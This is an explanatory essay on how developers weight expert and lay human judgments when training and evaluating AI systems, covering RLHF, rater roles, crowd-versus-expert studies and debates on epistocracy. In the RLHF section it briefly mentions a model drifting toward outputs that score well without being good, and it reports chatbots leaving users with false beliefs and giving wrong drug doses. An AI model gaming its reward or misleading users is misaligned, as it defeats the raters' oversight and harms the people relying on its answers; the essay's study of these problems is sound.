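# Weighting expert and lay human judgment in AI systems

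## What human input is and how its value varies

Weighting human judgment in AI systems means deciding how much each person's label, rating, choice or correction should count when developers train a model or check its output. Anyone who supplies such a judgment is a rater (also called an annotator, labeler or teacher). An expert is a rater with training or a track record in the subject. A lay rater, such as a crowd worker or an ordinary user, has no special training in it. Developers rely on both groups, which often disagree.

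Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether an elderly patient with weak kidneys should take less of a medicine, and the chatbot answers that the usual dose is fine. A pharmacist looks the drug up and marks the answer wrong. The patient reads the answer and finds it clear and trustworthy. A contractor with a queue of tasks to finish prefers it to a second answer because it reads better. The doctor clicks thumbs-up and moves on. Three of the four judgments favour the answer, so a simple majority vote would approve the wrong dose.

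The pharmacist's judgment is valuable here mainly because it rests on external references. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) ran a real check of this kind in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*. They gave the medication lists of 100 geriatric patients to four chatbots, and a pharmacist scored all 1,600 answers against a German dosing database and the drugs' official product information. For three of the four chatbots, scores fell as kidney function worsened. (The chatbots date from October 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.) Raters who applied the scoring sheet agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.971, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the scores correlated only moderately with an expert panel's ratings, at 0.650, and the confidence interval ran from 0.012 to 0.912.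 Even when expert scoring is extremely consistent, it can remain unclear how well the scores match what other experts consider a good answer.

The patient's approval is worth less, though more than nothing. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that lay people rated AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as highly as doctors' answers, and said they would follow the AI's advice. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 115 people. On heartburn, about 74% agreed that accurate advice was accurate and 11% said the same of inaccurate advice, so a lay "yes" was more than six times as likely when the advice was sound. On headache with visual disturbance, the figures were 75% and 36%, a ratio of about two. These ratios are rough, because each condition had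 only one inaccurate answer and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which answers were accurate. Still, the same people's approval was about three times as strong a sign of accuracy for heartburn as for headache. Their self-rated health literacy had no significant association with how far they trusted the advice, so it is a poor way to pick the better judges.

The value of a contractor's choice depends on whether the contractor was paying attention and whether the task had a sensible answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue as a factor that shifts human judgments and a preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data. If both answers give a wrong dose and the form has no "both are bad" button, even a careful contractor has to choose based on style.

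### Where human input enters

Human judgment enters an AI system in four ways: labels, preference comparisons, user feedback and reviews of individual decisions. The same person's opinion serves a different purpose in each.

Labels are answers to a question about a single output. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors label outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. The contractors gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Labels are also used to build the classifiers that screen for unsafe content and the benchmarks that compare models, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

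A preference comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs. Much of its appeal is that choosing is easier than writing a good answer from scratch. People are still paid to make these comparisons, even though models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

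User feedback comes from people who are using the product for their own purposes, and nobody pays them to rate it. Most don't. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. The few who click are not a random sample, and they can be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong. In data from more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that conversations in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs drew thumbs-up at an above-average rate. (They had no way to see how the same users would have rated a better reply.)

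User feedback also includes written corrections, which carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve their answers in real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A small model fixed the problem in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it; a larger one went from 70% to 89%. The size of the gain is uncertain because an AI judged whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers had first used a model to filter out complaints that reflected only personal preferences, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints were judged to apply to every user with the same question.

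The fourth entry point is review of single decisions, where a person accepts, edits or rejects one output before it takes effect. Anthropic's code-scanning product, for example, suggests security patches for human review. The pharmacist does this kind of review if the check comes before the dose reaches the patient. There are no other raters to average out the reviewer's mistakes, so a single wrong decision takes effect.

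### How RLHF uses comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard procedure for turning preference comparisons into changes in a model's behaviour. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Ouyang and colleagues then took three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
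2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a single number predicting how people would rate it.
3. Reinforcement learning. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it close to the model from step 1, because a model that drifts too far can find outputs that score well without being good.

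Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, with new comparisons of the newest model's outputs. No human rates anything during step 3, so if the raters in step 2 favoured fluent answers over correct ones, the reward model will keep scoring fluent answers higher at every update.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step between the ranking and the reward model: when several people have judged the same output, an aggregation rule combines their judgments. InstructGPT mostly did not need one because, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each.

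The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output) over all the comparisons. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

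The formula has a term for each output but none for the rater. As Liu and colleagues spell out, this assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, although real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Under that assumption, disagreement is just noise around a fixed preference, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that enough labels will average it out.

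Rater errors don't cancel out if they lean one way. Suppose one pharmacist prefers an answer with the right dose, and three contractors prefer a smoother answer with the wrong one. The best-fitting probability that the right dose is preferred is one in four, which puts its reward about 1.1 below that of the wrong dose. Four hundred labels in the same proportions would give the same gap, with more apparent certainty. If each comparison gets only one label, the conflict may never show up, because the pharmacist and the contractors will have judged different pairs. Later researchers can't always undo the pooling, since preference datasets don't reliably record which rater made which choice.

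*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks where a program can check the outcome. Human comparisons matter most for tasks without such a check, where it is also hardest to tell which raters were right.

### Four sources of difference

Raters differ in reliability, meaning how often their answers match the correct one on a given kind of question. Agreement between raters is a poor measure of reliability. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this does not mean they were wrong the other 27.4% of the time. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined a sample of an Anthropic preference dataset and sorted the cases on which their annotators tended to disagree. They attributed 28% to subjective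 questions, 29% to people using different criteria, and 37% to people drawing the line in different places on the same criterion, so plain mistakes can account for very few of the cases. This was a small qualitative study of one dataset, but it suggests that not every minority answer should be treated as an error.

Expertise varies by question. A pharmacist who knows the right dose may not be a good judge of whether a frightened patient will understand the wording. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes work by Kim and colleagues in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more helpful than sleep specialists' answers, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. Either group could be right, depending on whether "helpful" means useful to read or likely to improve sleep. Expertise also matters less for some questions than for others.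 In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' answers to 70 real drug queries with those of ChatGPT 3.5, and all three preferred the physicians' answers.

Effort is the part of a rater's performance that pay and checking can change. The contractor in the dosing example might have caught the error with ten minutes and an incentive to look for it. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items beyond their expertise, but a contractor paid per finished item has a reason not to. Users of a product have a different incentive problem, because rating an answer interrupts their work and brings them nothing.

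Standing is a person's claim to a say in a decision because of who they are or how it affects them, regardless of how accurate their judgment is. If two dosing schedules are equally safe, the patient who has to live with one of them has a claim to choose, and that claim doesn't depend on how much medicine they know. Coyne distinguishes raters who give developers reasons by what they say from those who do so by who they are. He describes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority. He doubts that a lone contractor has authority just from doing the job, but a representative group might if the developers agreed to be bound by it.

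A single quality score for each rater can't show how the rater's accuracy varies by type of question. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 95% of dosing questions and 60% of questions about clear wording, and a patient has the reverse record. On an even mix, both score 77.5%. A rule that uses this score will give them equal weight on every question, when the pharmacist should get more weight on dosing and the patient more on wording. The scores also change with the mix of questions, even if neither rater's accuracy on either type does. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to models that give each rater a single fixed rationality parameter, a number for how consistently the rater picks the better option.

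A single accuracy score also doesn't show how much effort a rater makes. Suppose a rater is 95% accurate when attentive, but pays attention to only half of the two-option tasks and guesses on the rest. That rater will be right 72.5% of the time, the same score as a less accurate rater who always tries hard could get. Better pay or closer checking could raise the first rater's score to 95% but wouldn't improve the second's. The score can't measure standing, which isn't a kind of accuracy.

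### Equal weight is a choice of weights

Developers who pool all their comparisons without adjusting them are still choosing weights, often unequal ones. A pooled average weights every comparison equally, so a contractor who labels 5,000 pairs has fifty times the influence of a pharmacist who labels 100. InstructGPT's training also weighted judgments, though less visibly. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs and a ranking of four yields 6, and the researchers scaled the loss so that each ranking counted once. They did this to stop the reward model from overfitting, but it also affected how much influence each contractor's work had. Their screening test was another weighting rule, because it gave zero weight to everyone who was turned away.

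There are two decent arguments for weighting everyone's judgment equally. If developers don't know who is reliable, they have no basis for favouring anyone, and if the question is whose wishes should prevail, fairness may require one person, one vote. Neither argument applies to questions whose answers can be looked up, such as the correct dose of a drug. Even on questions of value, Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group.

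The choice can change results substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The flips alone don't prove that the new verdicts are better, since an inconsistent rater may be careless or may have no settled view on the question.

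## Deciding what each judgment is for

Whether removing inconsistent raters improves a dataset depends on what the raters were there to do. If they were applying a company's content policy, inconsistent raters are unreliable and the developers should drop them. If they were there to show what the public finds harmful, dropping them makes the survey less accurate, because some of the public has no settled view. Developers can use Coyne's three roles for raters to decide this before they collect any labels.

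### The three roles

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. The designers lose nothing by overruling a rater who disagrees, because the raters are meant to reproduce the designers' own view.

In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something new, so ignoring them would be irrational. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about public attitudes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

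In the authority role, a group's decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they think it is mistaken, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne requires that the group be representative and that the designers agree to be bound by its decision.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting judgments:

| Role | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to check answers | How to combine them |
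|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters' | A single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare raters with each other | A single verdict |
| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement with the designers or each other | Keep the percentages |
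| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement with the designers or each other | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a joke offensive. If their job is to apply a policy (the extension role), the other 40 have misapplied it and the label is "offensive". In a survey of attitudes, the finding is that 60% of raters consider the joke offensive, and replacing that figure with the single label "offensive" discards the split in opinion that the survey was meant to measure.

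For questions of fact, Coyne uses Condorcet's jury theorem to defend a single verdict. Under the theorem, a majority is more reliable than its members if they are independent and each is right more than half the time. A majority of five such raters is right about 84% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, so the raters need to know the subject. Agreement is a weak check even among knowledgeable raters, since pharmacists who rely on the same outdated table will agree on its errors. An up-to-date reference is a better check where one exists.

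Some roles can be combined. A trial jury, for example, has authority partly because it tends to find the truth. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a group can't bind the designers if the designers pick its members for agreeing with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the public, in which case they should choose raters who are good at tracking those.

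### The roles in practice

InstructGPT is the clearest case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they hired accordingly. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the answers matched their own. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7 and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on writing, but made the final choice subjectively. The roughly 40 people they hired could ask about edge cases in a shared chat room. The screening doesn't seem to have made contractors agree more with each other, since a separate group hired without it agreed 77.3% of the time, slightly more often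 than the screened group.

The contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data. The researchers then changed the instructions, so the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers also told them to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this is partly why the model sometimes hedged on simple questions. Using raters to extend the designers' judgment also spreads the designers' mistakes, and comparing the raters with the designers can't catch those.

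Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing instead of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. Coyne reads this as giving the workers the evidence role, and the researchers' stated hope for the "wisdom of the crowd" supports that reading. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result for extension, but raters who supply independent evidence may have good reasons to disagree with the researchers.

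It is less clear what the workers' judgments were evidence of. They weren't reliable on facts. The researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The judgments couldn't show what the public thinks either, because about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers also left out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, which loses some of the detail that a survey of attitudes would keep.

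Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, in which a developer specifies what kinds of people should decide a case and a model predicts how they would vote. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge toxic comments. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share implicit in a large toxicity dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The method centers on whose voices count, but it doesn't meet Coyne's own conditions for authority. The moderators chose the juries' make-up and could change it if they disliked the verdict, and the jurors never voted on the new comments themselves. This is closer to developers choosing whom to listen to than to a legislature that binds them.

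### What goes wrong when roles are confused

Coyne calls the first failure self-defeat, where one part of the process undoes another. If developers recruit people from many backgrounds to learn about harms their staff would miss, then drop everyone who disagrees with the staff, they lose the information they were looking for. He sees a minor case in InstructGPT, where the self-assessment looked for people who could recognise offence against particular groups, but any flag that the researchers hadn't raised would have counted against them in the agreement test. His example from Anthropic is less convincing. He objects that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' own judgment, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems.

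Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to pick their own role. One applies company policy, another reports what most people think, and a third votes for what they want, so the resulting dataset has no single meaning. Coyne's example is the instruction to InstructGPT's contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This is a little unfair because the full instructions defined each word at length, but they did mix roles. For borderline cases, they told contractors to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves, which elicits the rater's preferences rather than the designers'.

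Preventing fragmentation takes more than a well-worded question. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (a measure like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters). A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. A third group answered the same question with only a short definition and reached 0.15. Without the guidelines, people seem to have fallen back on their own views. Coyne's sample wordings are therefore unlikely to be enough by themselves. (The high agreement in the second group shows that people applied the same standard, not that the standard was a good one.)

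The third failure, misattribution, happens when a company describes its process as one role and runs it as another. Suppose a company announces that a representative panel decided how cautious its medical chatbot should be, but its staff had removed panellists who disagreed with them. If the chatbot then harms someone, the company can point to the panel, even though it never gave up control. Coyne thinks this is particularly serious because responsibility seems to shift away from the people who still have it. InstructGPT's researchers did well by this standard because they said openly that their own preferences shaped the model, and that they weren't claiming that they, their contractors or their customers were the right people to consult.

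### Splitting one rating into three

Coyne mainly recommends splitting ratings into separate questions, each with its own raters and rules. Ouyang and colleagues had already made a similar change. They first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class.

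Suppose a patient with weak kidneys asks a chatbot about a painkiller. The chatbot tells her to take half the usual dose and, if she feels dizzy, to wait a day before calling a doctor. The question "Is this a good answer?" contains at least three separate questions.

**Factual accuracy.** Whether half the usual dose is correct is a question of fact that pharmacists are best placed to answer. Developers could ask them whether the dose matches the product information for the patient's level of kidney function, and could test the pharmacists on cases with known answers. If two pharmacists disagree, a third can check the product information.

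**Clarity.** Whether patients understand the answer is also a question of fact, but patients supply better evidence on it than pharmacists do. Developers should recruit people like the chatbot's users, including some who read poorly, and ask them how many tablets they would take tonight and when they would call a doctor. This is more useful than asking whether the answer is clear. If 10 out of 20 get both right, the developers should record 50% and not round it to "clear" or "unclear".

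**Acceptable risk.** Clinicians can estimate how often dizziness in such patients is a sign of something dangerous, but they have no special authority to say whether that risk is worth taking to avoid unnecessary calls. If the chatbot gives the patient the figures, she can decide for herself, but the developers still have to choose default advice for everyone. A representative group of patients could make that choice with authority if it had the clinicians' estimates and the company had promised to follow its decision. If the company won't promise that, it should call the group advisory and take responsibility for the choice.

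Someone then has to combine the results, and a simple average can be dangerous. Suppose answer A gives the right dose, half the patients understand it, and 45% of the panel accept its advice on when to call a doctor. Answer B gives the wrong dose, but every patient understands it and the whole panel accepts its advice on when to call. With each part scored out of 100, A averages 65 and B about 67, so B ranks higher despite the wrong dose. B's clarity makes it more dangerous, because patients will understand the wrong dose and take it.

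Developers could avoid this by rejecting every answer with a wrong dose before they compare the rest. That is a value judgment too, though an easy one. It would be harder to choose between a slightly imprecise answer that patients follow correctly and a precise one they often misread. Coyne accepts that splitting the rating doesn't settle such conflicts, and says developers must decide which of the three roles should. He also concedes that separate processes cost more.

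### Facts to experts, values to everyone?

Lay people know many facts about their own lives that experts don't, such as whether they can split a tablet with arthritic hands or have anyone to call at night. So sending questions of fact to experts and questions of value to everyone works for the dosing question but not for the clarity question. Coyne argues that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm the people it affects. He draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in some social positions are better placed to know certain things. He thinks a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions for finding harms. Averaging a panel's answers could hide a danger that only one panellist spotted.

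Experts' factual answers can also include value judgments. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of language models in psychiatry, two psychiatrists labelled clinical notes and disagreed mostly about whether a note contained enough information to act on. How much is enough depends partly on how bad a wrong diagnosis would be compared with a delay, which isn't a purely medical question. They also disagreed on diagnoses. When at least one of them diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did so 92.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

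*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* notes that schools of therapy define helpful communication differently. A therapist who marks a chatbot's reply as unhelpful may therefore be applying one school's values. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, so expert judgment may deserve little extra weight even on a factual question. Developers can make it less likely that experts' values are treated as expertise by asking them separately how likely a harm is and whether it is acceptable.

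Even if each group answers its own part well, combining the answers may not reproduce the judgment people would make about the whole. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules, including a dress code and a school meal policy. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content, and the researchers counted any listed feature as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each condition judged each of 2,000 items. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The answers of participants who identified features usually implied more violations. Giving them context, such as that the clothes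 were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

A developer who collects facts and then applies a rule mechanically may therefore build a stricter system than people want. The participants were all crowd workers, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be with real experts. The result is still a reason to show the patient panel the whole answer along with the experts' findings, rather than calculate acceptable risk from a checklist.

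### Does knowing better give someone a right to decide?

"Values to everyone" also faces the philosophical objection that if some people are better judges of moral questions, perhaps their views should count for more. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that everyone should have a vote but that the wiser or more virtuous person's judgment is worth more. He proposed extra votes for the educated, but never enough for them to outweigh everyone else combined. On a panel of 10 experts and 90 lay people, that limit would keep each expert's vote worth less than nine lay votes. Mill also held that a person should decide matters that concern only them, however much wiser someone else may be.

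Mill admitted that it is impossible to tell which of two individuals is wiser. He used occupation as a rough guide, assuming that a banker is probably more intelligent than a tradesman, though he also wanted examinations open to anyone. Developers who weight raters by job title use a similar shortcut. They can test raters instead if the question is about dosing, but a test of moral wisdom would need an answer key that people accept.

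*Estlund on Epistocracy* explains that the philosopher David Estlund finds two replies inconclusive: that political questions have no true answers, and that everyone knows the answers equally well. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that even a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Power over people who haven't consented needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people won't agree on who the moral experts are. In a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound, he also pointed out that educated people might share a bias that nobody has thought to measure, and that it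 could outweigh the benefits of their education.

His opponent in that debate, the economist Bryan Caplan, answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming what it was meant to prove. But Estlund thinks a procedure must be fair and also do better than chance at finding good decisions, as a jury trial does. He doesn't rest his case on numbers, or on fairness alone, since a coin toss would be just as fair as an election.

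The case for competence is stronger when used to decide whom to exclude. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues only that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not that experts should be in charge. A defendant convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence has a fair complaint even if the verdict is correct, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against ignorant voters. He concedes that any test of voters would favour some kinds of knowledge in ways that reasonable people could reject. Someone who cares mainly about civil liberties, for example, might see no need for questions on economics. He concludes that restricting the vote may be unjust, but less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide for everyone.

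These arguments are about governments, which can force people to comply. Most people can stop using a chatbot, so the arguments apply less strongly to chatbots than to an AI system that decides who receives a benefit. They still help to distinguish believing someone from obeying them. Developers who give a pharmacist's answers about dosing more weight are treating those answers as better evidence. Estlund's objection doesn't apply to that, but it does apply if the pharmacist's view of which risks are worth taking becomes the default for every patient. For that decision, Brennan's argument supports a minimum standard, such as a short test of whether panel members understand the clinicians' estimates. It doesn't justify giving the pharmacist's vote more weight than the votes of others who pass.

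## Choosing between experts and lay people

A pharmacist may be the best single judge of a dose, but asking several lay people and taking the majority answer can be cheaper. Whether that works depends on how accurate the lay people are, how often they make the same mistakes, and what everyone costs.

### What a majority of lay raters is worth

Suppose each lay rater is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of five is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

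10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five raters are right. Five lay raters are slightly less accurate than an expert who is right 85% of the time, and seven are slightly more accurate, at 87.4%.

Now suppose one question in five contains a trap, such as a confident answer based on an outdated dosing table. Lay raters are right on 10% of the traps and 85% of the other questions, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A large crowd will get almost every trap wrong, so adding more people can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

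| Lay raters | One | Majority of five | Majority of seven | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 83.7% | 87.4% | nearly 100% |
| Each right 70% of the time, one question in five a trap | 70% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 80% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 31.7% | 29.0% | nearly 0% |

Suppose a lay judgment costs $1 and an expert judgment $10 (both prices are invented). If errors are independent, seven lay raters cost $7 and are 2.4 points more accurate than the expert. At $2 per lay judgment they would cost $14, and the expert would be the better buy unless the added accuracy were worth the extra $4. If there are traps, no number of lay raters will match the expert's accuracy.

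Some real questions are harder than others for many raters at once. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three PhD students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The crowd workers and the models disagreed more on texts that divided the students. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous texts and coding rules, and clarifying a vague rule increased agreement. They had no answer key, so they couldn't tell how often everyone agreed on a wrong answer.

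### Where crowds match experts

Early evidence favoured crowds. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They compared these with existing expert labels on five language tasks. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers checked how closely one expert's ratings tracked those of five other experts, then how many workers they had to average to do as well. On average it took four. It took two for anger and nine for surprise, and for fear even ten workers fell slightly short. (All 7,000 ratings cost $2, so the study is no guide to current prices.)

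In another task, workers decided what the word "president" meant in 177 passages. The majority answer differed from the expert label once, and the expert label was wrong. But anyone fluent in English could do these tasks, so the results don't show that a crowd can do work that requires expertise, such as checking a drug dose.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing Experts and Novices for AI Data Work* that the value of expertise varied even within one project. They recruited 11 experienced volunteer listeners from 7 Cups, an online peer-support service, and 15 Mechanical Turk workers with no counselling background. Both groups earned $20 an hour to chat with a bot that played a young man after a breakup, then go back through the conversation to improve the bot.

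The crowd workers were as good as the listeners at labelling the purpose of their own messages, such as showing empathy or asking an open question. Adding the crowd workers' labelled messages to the training data raised the score of the bot's classifier from 0.517 to 0.589, where 1 is perfect, while adding the listeners' messages instead raised it to 0.576. The listeners did better at work that required more knowledge of such conversations. They corrected about twice as many of the bot's replies, and the lines they wrote for it showed more emotion and added more to its story. Of the 15 new message categories that crowd workers proposed, 11 were similar to existing ones.

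The listeners found the tasks easier than the crowd workers did but enjoyed them less, and described them as tedious and repetitive. Bored people may stop paying attention or quit, which is a reason to save experts for tasks that use their knowledge. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether boredom made the listeners' labels worse.

Experts may also take longer without getting better results. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023) asked 60 people to improve a text summary, a photo or a 3D model by repeatedly ranking a program's suggestions. Novices reached expert-level quality. People with more expertise went through more rounds and were less satisfied at the end.

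### Expert and crowd preferences

Preference comparisons often have no reference answer, so researchers can measure how much experts and crowd workers differ but not who is right. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of model outputs, two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant domain.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups chose opposite winners (a reversal) on 9.2% of these pairs, and gave different verdicts on 23.6% when ties counted as a verdict. Estimates of the reversal rate for the full dataset range from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one treats pairs on which members of the same group disagreed.

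The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Many of these disagreements may involve one expert calling a tie, but one expert's choice still poorly predicts another's. A developer who replaces one crowd label with one expert label may mostly be replacing one person's taste with another's.

The groups did rank the six models in the same order, but Jha shows that this was partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart. With ten models spread over the same range, switching from one group to the other would change the order about 86% of the time. Developers who only want to know which of two very different models people prefer can probably use either group. Treating the groups as interchangeable is riskier when each label matters.

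### Recent evidence from medicine, law and coding

Lay people can be poor at telling medical chatbots apart. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a 2026 comparison of ten lay people and five physicians, the lay people rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The groups were small, but adding more lay raters wouldn't fix this kind of shared error.

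People with medical training also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had a mix of medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers check chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages, mostly ones on which these annotators disagreed with each other or with an AI judge. In 70% of the comparisons on these passages, the medical expert found an error where the first annotator had found none. That isn't the miss rate for ordinary text, because the researchers picked passages that already looked suspicious. The medical experts also saw comments describing the suspected errors, which may have helped them find real errors or encouraged them to agree with false alarms.

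When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, only slightly more often than chance would produce. About 89% of their verdicts were "error", and two people giving that verdict at random at the same rate would agree about 80% of the time. Fact-checkers who looked up published sources agreed with each other 67% of the time.

Hiring different physicians may not reduce disagreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but consistent differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Two equally strict physicians can still differ in accuracy, which the analysis couldn't measure. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled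 the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving physicians complete, clearly worded cases might therefore help more than replacing them, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

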